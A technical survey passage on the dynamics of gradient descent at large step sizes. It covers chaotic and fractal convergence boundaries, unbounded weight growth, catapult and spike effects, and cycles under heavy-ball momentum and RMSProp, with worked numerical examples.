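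If f₀ is nearly flat across a ripple, the ripple's minimum loses stability at η = 2ε. In Kong and Tao's simulation, chaos began at about η = 3.5ε, while the run was still inside one ripple. Calculating how far the largest step can carry the run puts the threshold for escaping the ripple at about η = 4.6ε. Between 3.5ε and 4.6ε, each ripple can therefore have its own small chaotic attractor.

Larger barriers can be impossible to cross at any ε, because the push from the ripples is bounded. For f₀ = k(x² − 1)² with the sine ripple, the barrier's steepest slope exceeds the largest push when k is above 3√3/8 ≈ 0.65. The random map then has two separate long-run distributions, one in each well. A run would always cross eventually under the Gaussian noise of Azizian and colleagues.

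It is not known whether the losses of real networks have such ripples. Kong and Tao show how ripples could arise when a network with periodic activation functions fits data with fine detail. They also trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the noise that an aircraft wing section makes. It converged at a step size of 0.0005 but kept fluctuating at 0.02. Their theory could explain the fluctuations, but so could an ordinary cycle or a chaotic attractor of the kind in the one-weight model.

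### A chaotic boundary around a region that converges

In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar study a network that multiplies two lists of weights, u and v, to produce the number u·v. The loss is (u·v − y)²/2, and with one weight in each list and y = 1 this is the two-weight network of the earlier sections. Writing S = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², they prove that the largest step size that works from a given start is

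η* = min{ 1/|y| , 8 / (S + √(S² − 16y(u·v − y))) }

For almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to a zero-loss solution if η is below η* and doesn't if η is above it. With target 1, η* is 1/12 from (5, 5) and about 0.62 from (2.5, 0.41). A run from (2.5, 0.41) with η = 0.5 therefore converges, even though it starts near a part of the zero-loss curve where the loss curves too sharply for gradient descent to settle at that η.

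The proof reduces all the weights to two numbers, z = η(u·v − y) and s = ηS. With μ = ηy, one step gives

z_next = z(1 + μz + z² − s)
s_next = (1 + z²)s − 4z(z + μ)

When u = v, these equations become the cubic map of Chen and colleagues with a = μ. The boundary of the convergence region is where h = s − 4 − μz is zero. Substituting the update into h gives

h_next = (1 + μz + z²)h

When η|y| is below 1, the factor in brackets is always positive, so a run never crosses the boundary. In weight space, the region with h < 0 is the inside of an ellipsoid. Runs converge from nearly every starting point inside it and diverge from nearly every one outside.

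Runs that start exactly on the boundary stay there, and z follows

z_next = z³ − 3z

With z = 2cos θ, this map again triples the angle. Gradient descent therefore has topological entropy of at least ln 3, and cycles of every length, at every step size below 1/|y|, however small. The entropy comes from the boundary, which almost no run touches. With y = 1 and η = 0.001, the boundary lies where the squared norm of the weights is about 4,000, and runs from ordinary starting weights go smoothly to a solution.

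Near the boundary, the chaos is transient. With y = 1 and η = 0.5, each step multiplies h by about 2.56 on average while a run stays close to the boundary. A run that starts at h = −10⁻⁶ moves irregularly for only about 15 steps before it leaves the boundary and converges. Starting 2.56 times closer to the boundary adds about one irregular step.

Those few steps are enough to scramble the outcome. With η = 0.5 and target 1, the boundary crosses the line v = 0 at u ≈ 2.739. Three runs that start just inside it end at very different solutions:

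| Start (u, v) | End with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| (2.73, −0.01) | (1.299, 0.770) |
| (2.73, 0) | (−1.242, −0.805) |
| (2.73, 0.01) | (1.005, 0.995) |

With η = 0.1, all three end within 0.002 of one another, near (2.74, 0.365).

Liang and Montúfar prove a stronger version of this sensitivity. Every ball around a point on the boundary, however small, contains starting points that converge to zero-loss solutions of every possible norm, including arbitrarily large ones. It also contains a starting point that converges to the saddle at zero. The starting points that converge to the saddle or to solutions with sharpness above 2/η have zero volume. But for every interval of sharpness between 2|y| and 2/η, a positive volume of starting points in the ball converges to solutions with sharpness in that interval. In the example above, the final sharpness could be anything between 2 and 4.

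For a fixed starting point, raising the step size shrinks the ellipsoid until its surface reaches that point, which happens at η* if η* is below 1/|y|. Searching for the largest step size that still converges therefore leads into the sensitive zone. Liang and Montúfar conclude that training near the critical step size has no simple preference for flat, balanced or small-norm solutions. This is consistent with the drift towards flatter solutions in the previous section, which applies to runs already close to the zero-loss set.

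### How weight decay makes the boundary fractal

Without weight decay, the boundary is a smooth ellipsoid. Adding weight decay, the penalty λ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/2, to the loss makes the boundary a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale. This is surprising because weight decay also removes the infinitely large solutions.

The case y = 0 with one weight in each list shows how the detail begins. On the line v = 0, each step multiplies u by 1 − ηλ and leaves v at zero, so the run converges to zero however large u starts. Near the line, v grows while u² is above about 2/η, but if v starts small enough, u shrinks below that level before v grows large enough to prevent convergence. The convergence region therefore has a spike along the line that extends to infinity and narrows with distance. Liang and Montúfar prove that nearly every start with |u·v| < a·exp(−bS) converges, for some positive constants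 a and b. Without weight decay, every point on the line is a fixed point and the distant ones are unstable, so the spike has no width.

Near the boundary, the update map sends three different regions onto the same region. Any starting point that lands in the spike after one step also converges, so these points form further spikes. The same reasoning applies to the new spikes, so there are spikes at ever smaller scales. In the coordinates u·v and S, the whole boundary consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself.

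Liang and Montúfar estimate the boundary's dimension at 1.249 for y = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. This dimension measures how fast the number of square boxes needed to cover the curve grows as the boxes shrink, and it is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled area. If the start is uncertain by a distance δ, the chance of wrongly predicting whether training converges shrinks roughly like δ^(2 − 1.249) = δ^0.751. Specifying the start ten times more precisely therefore makes errors about 5.6 times rarer, a moderate loss of predictability compared with a smooth boundary, where they would become ten times rarer.

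Which solution a run reaches can also be sensitive to where it starts. When λ is below |y|, a run that converges to a solution reaches either the one nearest to its start or the one farthest from it. Each step only rescales u + v and u − v, and the outcome depends on how many times the rescaling flips a sign. Both outcomes occur arbitrarily close to infinitely many points of the boundary. If η is below half of a bound that guarantees convergence, the run always reaches the nearest solution.

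Large steps also destroy conserved quantities, such as u² − v², which gradient flow preserves in the two-weight network. For gradient descent, Liang and Montúfar prove that any continuous function of the two weights that is conserved along every run must be constant on the whole plane. This holds with or without weight decay, when η|y| is below 1 and λ is small enough. The proof uses starting points close to the boundary, from which runs can reach any point of the plane. On runs that stay well inside the boundary, u² − v² can still be almost constant.

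### Stretching and folding

The map z³ − 3z is chaotic on the interval [−2, 2] because it stretches and folds the interval, much as a baker stretches a strip of dough to three times its length and folds it into three layers. It stretches each of the pieces [−2, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 2] over the whole interval, reversing the middle one. After n steps, it has stretched each of 3ⁿ small pieces over the whole interval, so points that start close together can end up far apart, and any small piece eventually contains points that land anywhere in the interval.

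Folding also explains why such different solutions are reachable from one small ball. We can trace any destination backwards, always taking the same one of the three layers, and the path approaches a fixed point of the reduced map on the boundary. The boundary points that later land on this fixed point are dense in the boundary, so we can continue the path backwards into any ball that touches the boundary. Running forwards from the point reached in the ball then leads to the chosen destination.

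Folding may be common in larger models. For networks with polynomial activation functions and a polynomial loss, Liang and Montúfar prove that, except at finitely many step sizes, the update map folds weight space into layers in a regular way outside a set of zero volume. They don't prove that the folded image of a region covers the region, or that the region contains a boundary between outcomes. If either condition fails, folding need not produce chaos.

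Liang and Montúfar's exact results extend to factorizing a matrix if the starting columns that belong to different singular values are perpendicular. Each pair of columns then trains separately, like the network that factorizes a number. This covers identity initialization, which people use for linear residual networks. For other starting points, the simulations showed similar sensitivity, and Liang and Montúfar expect at least transient chaos near perpendicular starting points.

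### Tests on ReLU networks

Liang and Montúfar also trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. They varied the step size η and ran each case for 5,000 steps from the same random initialization. At smaller step sizes, the final sharpness was close to 2/η, and both the sharpness and the norm of the weights changed smoothly with η. At larger step sizes, both jumped when η changed slightly, and the final sharpness took almost every value below 2/η, as in the number-factorizing network.

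They then added weight decay, fixed the step size and varied the start within a random two-dimensional slice of weight space. After 3,000 steps, the starts that led to low loss, to poor solutions and to divergence were intricately interleaved. Similar patterns appeared without weight decay, so the explanation for the smooth ellipsoid and its spikes must be incomplete for ReLU networks. A run that has reached a low loss and stopped there isn't on a chaotic attractor, so these maps are evidence of transient chaos. Lyapunov exponents measured over a finite stretch of training could likewise reflect either transient chaos or a chaotic attractor.

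The boundary between success and failure can also be fractal in the settings chosen before training. Sohl-Dickstein found this for step sizes in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024) by training networks at many closely spaced settings. But for the number-factorizing network without weight decay, training from almost every start succeeds exactly when the step size is below η*.

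## When do the weights grow without bound?

The weights can grow without bound in two ways. They can grow slowly while the loss falls, because no finite weights minimize the loss. They can also overshoot further at every step, so that the loss explodes. Only the first can happen under gradient flow, because overshooting requires steps of finite length.

### Classifiers whose minimum lies at infinity

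Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalizes a network for giving the correct class less than full probability. With two classes it becomes the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's output if the correct label is positive and minus the output if it is negative. The loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero.

Take one weight and one example, with m = w. Gradient descent then adds η/(1 + e^w) to the weight at every step. The addition is always positive, so there is no fixed point and every run goes to infinity. Once w is large, each step adds about ηe^(−w) to w and therefore about η to e^w. After t steps e^w is about ηt, so

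w ≈ ln(ηt) and loss ≈ 1/(ηt)

With η = 1 and a start at 0, the weight is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

The same thing happens to a linear classifier if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector v gives every example a positive margin. If we flip the sign of the examples with negative labels, each margin is w·x. The gradient is then the sum over the examples of the loss's slope, which is always negative, times x. Its dot product with v is therefore negative at every w, so the gradient is never zero.

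Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, when the step size is below the classical limit, the weights after t steps are w = ŵ ln t plus a remainder. Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and it points in the max-margin direction, which separates the classes by the widest gap. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The weights take this direction because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate once the weights are large. The updates end up as positive combinations of those examples, which is the condition that characterizes ŵ.

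The direction converges very slowly, with an error that in general falls only like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. For the examples (1, 2) and (1, −1), ŵ is (1, 0). If the loss is the sum over both examples and η = 1, the first weight grows like ln t + 0.64 and the second approaches (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.23. The direction is about 1.8 degrees from ŵ after a thousand steps. After a million steps it is still about 0.9 degrees away, although the loss is about 10⁻⁶.

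Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers have this property if they have no bias terms. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, the norm of the weights grows like (ln t)^(1/L), where t is training time. In a ten-layer network, going from a thousand steps to a million would increase the norm by only about 7%.

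The result on the direction of the weights is weaker than the one for linear classifiers. Every limit point of the direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin, but directions with smaller margins can satisfy them too. The direction may not converge. Lyu and Li adapted a function with a spiral gully, from Absil and colleagues, to build a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Their proof about limit points covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, and for gradient descent it requires a smooth network and a sufficiently small step size.

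They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST. With a constant step size, the margin divided by the Lth power of the weight norm reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the step size as the loss fell, this normalized margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is far too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent.

### Regression without a minimum

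Squared error, too, sometimes approaches its lowest value only as the weights grow without bound. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, studied networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of at least two units, with the squared error integrated over an interval of inputs as the loss.

Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of the interval. Two ReLU units can produce a ramp of width δ across the jump, with a loss of δ/12. Narrowing the ramp always lowers the loss, but no finite weights can produce the jump, because the network's output is continuous. The ramp's slope is 1/δ, and each unit's slope is the product of its two weights, so at least one weight in each unit has magnitude 1/√δ or more.

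Gallon and colleagues proved that every gradient-flow run with a low enough initial loss diverges on this target. A run that doesn't go to infinity converges to a critical point, and every critical point here has a loss above a fixed positive number. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so a run that starts below that number can't reach a critical point.

For ReLU networks the jump matters. If the target's slope is bounded, the loss always has a finite minimum. Smooth activation functions can fail even on a polynomial target. With σ = tanh and a constant b other than 0, the Taylor expansion gives

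σ(b + hx) + σ(b − hx) = 2σ(b) + σ″(b)h²x² + terms of order h⁴

so two units with output weights of 1/(σ″(b)h²), plus a constant, approximate x² as closely as desired when h is small. The output weights go to infinity as h goes to 0, and no finite tanh network equals x² exactly.

The weights can also grow without bound when the dataset is finite. One example is a single unit with the logistic activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)), inputs 0, 1 and 2, and targets 0, 1 and 1. The unit can approach a sharp step between 0 and 1, but with a positive weight its output is strictly increasing, so it never gives the same value at 1 and 2.

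For gradient descent, Gallon and colleagues proved that if the loss approaches its lowest possible value on one of these targets, the weights must diverge. Their theorem does not establish whether the loss approaches that value, and a run could instead stop at a critical point with a higher loss.

### How fast the loss grows decides whether long steps diverge

The second kind of growth depends on how steeply the loss rises far from its minimum. The family f(x) = |x|^p/p, with p > 1, is enough to see the rule. Its slope has size |x|^(p−1), so one step of gradient descent gives

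x_next = x(1 − η|x|^(p−2))

A step moves the weight further from 0 exactly when η|x|^(p−2) is greater than 2. On a parabola (p = 2), this condition becomes η > 2, so it depends only on the step size.

When p > 2, gradient descent on the loss |x|^p/p takes steps that grow faster than the distance to the minimum at 0. Every run that starts with |x| > (2/η)^(1/(p−2)) therefore diverges. A smaller step size η moves this boundary outwards but never removes it. With p = 4 and η = 0.1, the boundary is √20 ≈ 4.47, and a run from 4.5 goes to −4.61, 5.20, −8.87, 60.8 and then about −22,400. Once |x| is large, each step multiplies log |x| by about p − 1, so the run goes from mild oscillation to overflow within a few steps.

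If p lies between 1 and 2, no run diverges, because far from 0 the steps are short relative to the distance from 0. But the curvature is infinite at the minimum, so a run that comes closer than (η/2)^(1/(2−p)) is pushed back out. A run at exactly that distance alternates between the two sides.

With p = 1.5 and η = 0.2, the two-cycle lies at distance 0.1² = 0.01 from the minimum at 0. The slope there is √0.01 = 0.1, so a step has length 0.02 and takes 0.01 to −0.01. Every start converges to this cycle except 0 and the isolated points that land on it exactly. While |x| is above 0.04, the weight moves towards 0 at every step. Once |x| is below 0.04, one step changes it to 0.2√|x| − |x|, which is at most 0.01, and after that |x| only rises towards 0.01. A run from 1 is within 0.1% of the cycle after ten steps. The run cycles even though the loss is convex with a single minimum.

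Squared loss in deep networks has p above 2. In a linear or ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, scaling all the weights by c scales the output by c^L and the squared error by roughly c^(2L), so p is 2L, which is already 4 with two layers. This is why gradient descent on the two-minimum loss diverges from every starting point beyond √(1 + 2/η), and why the convergence region that *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* calculates for factorizing a number is bounded at every step size. Cross-entropy grows only linearly in a wrong output, so p is L instead of 2L in directions where an example stays misclassified.

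Fast growth is also an obstacle to convergence proofs. Nguegnang and colleagues report that nobody has proved that SGD keeps the weights of a deep linear network bounded under plain squared loss. They proved boundedness, for suitable step sizes that change during training, after adding to the loss a penalty on the norm of the weights that grows at least as fast as the loss. The rule above applies to plain gradient descent, but RMSProp has a trapping region on parabolas where gradient descent diverges.

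### Logistic regression with long steps

The logistic loss of a linear classifier grows roughly linearly on the wrong side of an example and flattens out on the right side. If every example has norm at most 1, the gradient does too. Each step then has length at most η, the learning rate, so training can't diverge through larger and larger overshoots.

The loss can still oscillate. Suppose the examples are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −0.5), both with positive labels, and we train from zero on the average loss with η = 20. Over the first five steps, the loss goes from 0.69 to 0.75, 0.70, 0.86, 0.57 and 0.65. A step that lowers the loss on one example raises it on the other, because they push the second weight in opposite directions. But both push the first weight up, and it gains between 0.8 and 1 at each of these steps. As it grows, both margins become positive and the oscillation dies out.

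Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, proved that the weights grow without bound for every separable dataset and every constant step size. The usual convergence proof tracks the distance from the weights to a reference point, and it fails at large step sizes because of a term η²‖g‖², where η is the step size and g is the gradient. If every example has a margin of at least γ in the direction of some unit vector v, then moving the reference point an extra η/(2γ) along v produces a gain at least as large as that term, for any η.

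Once the loss has fallen to 1/η, the sharpness is at most 1/η, half the stability limit of 2/η, and the loss falls monotonically from then on. Wu and colleagues showed that the loss reaches this level after at most on the order of η steps, then falls roughly like 1/(ηt). With a budget of T steps, a step size proportional to T therefore gives a loss of about 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. They also constructed a dataset on which a run whose loss never rises can't reach a loss lower than about 1/T.

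The oscillation may end much sooner than their bound suggests. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that above a threshold step size it lasts at most C(ln η)^q steps, where q depends only on the margin γ and the rank of the data (the number of independent directions among the examples). If the rank is at most 2, q is zero, so the oscillation lasts at most C steps for any η above the threshold. But for high-rank data with a small margin, q is huge. At γ = 0.1 it can exceed 200, so the new bound improves on the old one only at astronomically large step sizes. Gong and Li prove no lower bound, so the true dependence on η is unknown.

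A penalty on the norm of the weights gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. In the one-weight example, adding 0.0005w² to the loss stops the weight at about 5.2. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, found that long steps still help on separable data with such a penalty, cutting the number of steps from roughly κ to roughly √κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

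If the data aren't separable, the logistic loss has its minimum at finite weights even without a penalty. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, found that gradient descent can still end up in a cycle. The minimum is unstable when the step size η is above 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness at the minimum, and in their simulations a period-doubling cascade began at that threshold. Below 2/λ, the minimum attracts runs that start nearby, but runs that start far away may end up elsewhere. With one weight, every run converges if η is at most 1/λ. For any γ between 1 and 2, they construct a dataset on which gradient descent with η = γ/λ has both a stable cycle and a stable minimum. With two or more weights, they can also construct such datasets for γ below 1.

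Their constructions rely on outliers. One dataset has 250 examples with x = 1, 200 with x = −1 and 15 with x = 70, all with positive labels. The minimum is at w ≈ 0.22, and at η = 1.5/λ ≈ 6.3 a run that starts near it converges. Another run visits roughly

14.5, 11.8, 9.1, 6.4, 3.7, 1.2, −0.1

and then returns to 14.5. While w is positive, the outliers have enormous margins and contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the other examples push the weight down by at most 2.7 per step. As soon as it lands slightly below zero, the outliers become misclassified and throw it back up by about 14.

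Meng and colleagues also tried many starting points on two real datasets whose features lay between −1 and 1, and saw no cycles at step sizes below 2/λ. They suggest the scaling of the data explains this. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) investigates whether giving all examples the same length guarantees convergence for step sizes up to 2/λ.

Cycles like these can look like the edge of stability. If a dataset consists of seven independent copies of the one above, each starting at a different point of the cycle, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian stays constant above 2/η while the loss does not decrease.

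### The catapult

A run can also begin to diverge and then recover. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, named this the catapult effect and explained it with a network that has one hidden layer of n linear units. Its input is 1, its target is 0 and its output is F = u·v/√n, where u and v are the two lists of weights. The loss is F²/2. The curvature λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n is the tangent kernel of this network. One step of gradient descent changes the two quantities exactly to

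F_next = (1 − ηλ + η²F²/n)F
λ_next = λ + (ηF²/n)(ηλ − 4)

If ηλ starts below 2, the output shrinks and, in a wide network, λ hardly changes. If it starts between 2 and 4, the output grows at first, as it would in gradient descent on a parabola that is too steep for the step size. But by the second equation, λ falls at every step, and by more as F² grows. When F² becomes comparable with n, λ drops quickly, and once ηλ is below 2 the run can converge. If ηλ starts above 4, λ rises together with the output, and the run diverges.

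With n = 10,000 and η = 1, starting from F = 1 and λ = 3, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 4,000 in seven steps, while λ falls only to 2.5. Over the next two steps λ drops to 0.26, and the run then converges at λ ≈ 0.22. The weights get shorter throughout, and the output grows only because u and v line up with each other. This growth has to stop because |u·v| is at most half of ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², so F²/n can't exceed λ²/4.

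A wider network needs more steps for the output to build up, in proportion to ln n. The window for the catapult is therefore

2/λ₀ < η < 4/λ₀

where λ₀ is the initial curvature. The upper end agrees with the exact region for factorizing the number 0. (The catapult phase in the classification by Chen and colleagues is a different, milder effect.)

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the window on real networks trained with squared error and SGD, including a fully connected ReLU network on MNIST and a large residual network on CIFAR-10. For step sizes above 2/λ₀, the loss rose and then fell within ten steps, and the curvature dropped below 2/η. The upper limit for ReLU networks was about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀. They suspect that ReLU units lower the curvature in an additional way that they don't identify. For deep linear networks trained with logistic or exponential loss, *Implicit bias of deep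 linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found a catapult that depends on whether the data are separable.

### Loss spikes under mini-batch sampling

Gradient descent typically has one catapult, near the start. Under SGD the loss can spike again and again, and Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the same model to calculate when. Their inputs are numbers s₁, s₂ and so on, drawn one at a time with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the targets are all zero. While the output is small compared with √(n/η), the curvature λ barely moves, and a step on input sᵢ multiplies the output by about 1 − ηλsᵢ². The long-run growth rate is then

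G = Σ pᵢ ln|1 − ηλsᵢ²|

which is the exponent that decided the stability of SGD in the section on mini-batches.

If ηλs² is below 2 for the largest input, no draw can enlarge the output and spikes are impossible. If it is between 2 and 4, the outcome depends on the sign of G. When G is positive, a spike is almost certain in a wide network. When G is negative, the output usually shrinks, but an unlucky series of draws can still carry it up. The probability that it grows by a factor M is then about M^(−θ), where θ is the positive solution of

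Σ pᵢ|1 − ηλsᵢ²|^θ = 1

The same equation gives the power law for heavy tails in Kesten's theorem. The output has to reach about √(n/η) to reduce the curvature noticeably, so the chance of a large spike falls only as a power of the width. For the inputs 1, 0.9 and 0.5 with probabilities 0.55, 0.11 and 0.34, θ is about 0.10 when ηλ = 3.14. Even at a width of 10¹², a run whose output starts near 1 has roughly a one in four chance of a large spike. The chance is about one in 200 at ηλ = 2.60 and about one in 80 at 3.95, so a sharper starting point doesn't always make a spike more likely.

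You cannot tell from full-batch training which case applies. G can be positive where gradient descent converges smoothly and negative where it goes through a catapult, as in the one-weight model with two curvatures.

Gess and Heydecker also prove that, except with exponentially small probability, the curvature in this model can fall substantially only through large spikes. Label noise also leads to flat solutions, but through a slow drift along the zero-loss set during which the loss stays low. Azizian and colleagues analysed escapes that become rare as η shrinks, whereas Gess and Heydecker keep η fixed and let the width grow.

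Their theory suggests that using each drawn example k times in a row is a way to cause spikes on purpose. This raises every multiplier to the power k, which leaves the sign of G unchanged but divides θ by k.

Because the targets are zero, the output tends to zero in most runs when G is negative, and the chance of a later spike shrinks with it. In ordinary training, there may be no weights that fit the data. Sampling noise then keeps the errors from vanishing, so each series of unlucky draws starts from an error that has not shrunk toward zero. The theorems assume one example per step. They extend to ReLU units only for a special initialization that splits the network into two independent copies of the linear model, one for positive inputs and one for negative. In that case, a spike that flattens the loss for one sign of input can sharpen it for the other.

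## What do momentum, adaptive step sizes and weight decay add?

The state of training includes the optimizer's memory as well as the weights. Momentum stores one extra number per weight and Adam stores two. Two runs can reach the same weights and then follow different paths because their stored numbers differ. The descent inequality no longer applies, so cycles can appear on convex losses with a single minimum, and for some optimizers even on a parabola.

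### Momentum cycles on convex losses

Heavy-ball momentum, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1964, adds a fraction β of the previous displacement to each gradient step:

w_next = w − η∇f(w) + β(w − w_prev)

On a parabola with curvature λ this update is linear. The displacement from the minimum shrinks to zero when both roots of z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0 have magnitude below 1, which holds when η is below 2(1 + β)/λ. With β = 0.9 the limit is 3.8/λ, almost twice the limit for gradient descent. Above the limit the run diverges, and as with gradient descent, a parabola has no attracting cycle.

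If the curvature varies, heavy ball can have an attracting cycle at step sizes for which every parabola in the same range of curvatures is safe. Lessard, Recht and Packard found the best-known example in 2016. The loss has one weight and its slope is

25w for w < 1, w + 24 for 1 ≤ w < 2, and 25w − 24 for w ≥ 2

so the curvature is always 1 or 25 and the only minimum is at 0. Polyak's tuning, which converges fastest on parabolas with curvatures between 1 and 25, is η = 1/9 and β = 4/9. A run with these settings can visit

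0.647, −1.802, 2.116

in turn forever. All three points lie where the curvature is 25, and there both roots of the quadratic equation equal −2/3, so small displacements from the cycle die out just as quickly as small displacements from the minimum. The cycle and the minimum are both attractors. A run that starts at rest at 0.5 converges to 0, and one that starts at rest at 1 ends on the cycle. Gradient descent without momentum converges from every start on this loss if η is below 2/25.

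To find such cycles, one can choose the points first, use the update rule to work out the gradient at each point, and then check whether a loss with curvature in the allowed range can have those gradients. In one dimension, this means checking that the gradient rises between neighbouring points at an average rate within the range. For the three points above, the rates are 25 and about 8.7.

Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023), in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, used cycles to show that the problem isn't specific to Polyak's tuning. For any step size and momentum, the method either is slow on some parabola or fails to converge from some starting point on some smooth, strongly convex loss. Their cycles visit equally spaced points on a circle, and the result still holds if the cycle is slightly perturbed. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Acceleration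 of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*, extended the result to losses of one weight by rotating these cycles through a suitable angle and projecting them onto a line.

Ruling out such failures makes momentum slower. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Polyak's tuning shrinks the error on parabolas by a fraction of about 2/√κ per step, but Hernanz (2026), in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions*, proved that no fixed tuning guarantees more than 8/κ on all losses in the class with two or more weights. Gradient descent achieves about 2/κ. At κ = 10,000, the reduction per step is 2% for Polyak's tuning on parabolas, at most 0.08% for the guarantee on the whole class, and 0.02% for gradient descent. Hernanz also recounts a proof that Polyak's tuning is safe on the whole class exactly when κ is below 9 + 4√5, about 17.9.

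These worst-case results show that the method can get stuck in a cycle on some convex losses, but not how often this happens on neural network losses.

### RMSProp near the minimum of a parabola

RMSProp keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by its square root:

v_next = βv + (1 − β)g²
w_next = w − ηg / (√v_next + ε)

Here g is the gradient, and each weight has its own v. The division makes the update nonlinear even when the loss is a parabola. Close to the minimum both g and v are almost zero, so the denominator is almost ε and RMSProp behaves like gradient descent with step size η/ε. This gives the stability limit from the first section, η = 2ε/λ_max, where λ_max is the sharpness. (PyTorch puts ε outside the square root, as here. Keras and TensorFlow put it inside, and then the limit is 2√ε/λ_max.)

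With ε = 10⁻⁸ and curvature 1, the step-size limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸. A step size of 0.001 is 50,000 times larger, and gradient descent would overflow within a few dozen steps if it exceeded its own limit by that factor. RMSProp stays near the minimum because a large gradient also enlarges the denominator. Since v_next is at least (1 − β)g², no weight can move by more than η/√(1 − β) in one step, which is 10η for β = 0.99.

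Loh and colleagues used this to construct a trapping region. They divided the weights and √v by η, then defined an energy equal to the loss plus a multiple of the sum of all the √v. Outside a bounded set, every step lowers this energy, so every run ends up in a region where the weights are within Cη of the minimum and v is below C′η². The constants C and C′ are the same for all η above the limit. In the rescaled variables, the step size appears only in the ratio ε/η. This ratio is tiny at ordinary step sizes, so changing η does little except scale the dynamics up or down.

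The loss on the attractor is then roughly proportional to η². In one test, Loh and colleagues started RMSProp at η = 0.1 and divided the step size by ten whenever the average loss stopped falling. The average loss dropped after each of the four cuts, but it kept oscillating.

### What is inside the trapping region

For one weight the attractor is a two-cycle. If the weight alternates between w and −w, the squared gradient is the same at every step, so √v equals λ|w|. The step ηλ|w|/(λ|w| + ε) must then have length 2|w|, which gives

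|w| = η/2 − ε/λ

At η = 0.001 the weight alternates between about 0.0005 and −0.0005, and with curvature 1 the loss stays at 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. The amplitude is half the distance between η and the limit, whereas the amplitude of the gradient descent two-cycles in the earlier sections grew like the square root of that distance.

On this cycle, the effective step size (the step size divided by the denominator) times the curvature is exactly 2, which is the stability limit. The curvature is fixed here, so RMSProp reaches the limit by adjusting the effective step size through its running average of squared gradients. In gradient descent at the edge of stability, the sharpness adjusts to the step size instead.

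Loh and colleagues proved that, with several weights, two-cycles exist exactly when η is above the limit η* = 2ε/λ_max. The two points of each cycle are always mirror images, with the same memory at both. Just above the limit, one of these cycles attracts nearby runs, provided that the largest curvature belongs to a single direction and that direction involves every weight. Two steps then multiply a small deviation along the slowest direction by about 1 − 4(1 − η*/η). This factor is 0.96 when η is 1% above the limit.

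Far above the limit, each weight in such a cycle jumps between about η/2 and −η/2. At least one pattern of signs always gives such a cycle. If the weights are weakly coupled, every pattern does, so a loss with d weights has 2^(d−1) separate two-cycles, some of which may be unstable.

More complicated attractors appear when a two-cycle loses stability. In their main example Loh and colleagues took three weights, curvatures 0.5, 0.8 and 1.18, β = 0.98 and ε = 10⁻⁷, which puts η* at about 1.69 × 10⁻⁷. They found the following by computation:

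| Step size, as a multiple of η* | What attracts |
|---|---|
| just above 1 | a two-cycle |
| above 3.3 | a pair of closed curves |
| 6.20 | three pairs of closed curves and a pair of tori |
| 6.25 | apparently chaotic motion |
| 11.5 to 11.6 | closed curves with 3, then 6, 12 and 24 strands |

At 3.3 times the limit, the cycle's multipliers leave the unit circle as a complex pair instead of passing through −1, in what is called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. The run starts to spiral away from each point of the two-cycle and settles onto a closed curve around it, so it alternates between two curves while moving slowly around both. A run on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) has a further slow rotation. At 6.20 times the limit, the starting weights and memory determine which attractor the run reaches.

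Training appears able to become chaotic with only two weights. With β = 0.5 and a step size 15 times the limit, Loh and colleagues found an attracting two-cycle alongside a second set of runs that moved irregularly. Their evidence for chaos is a positive Lyapunov exponent measured over a finite part of the run, tens of thousands of steps in the surveys. No one has proved that a chaotic attractor exists in these examples.

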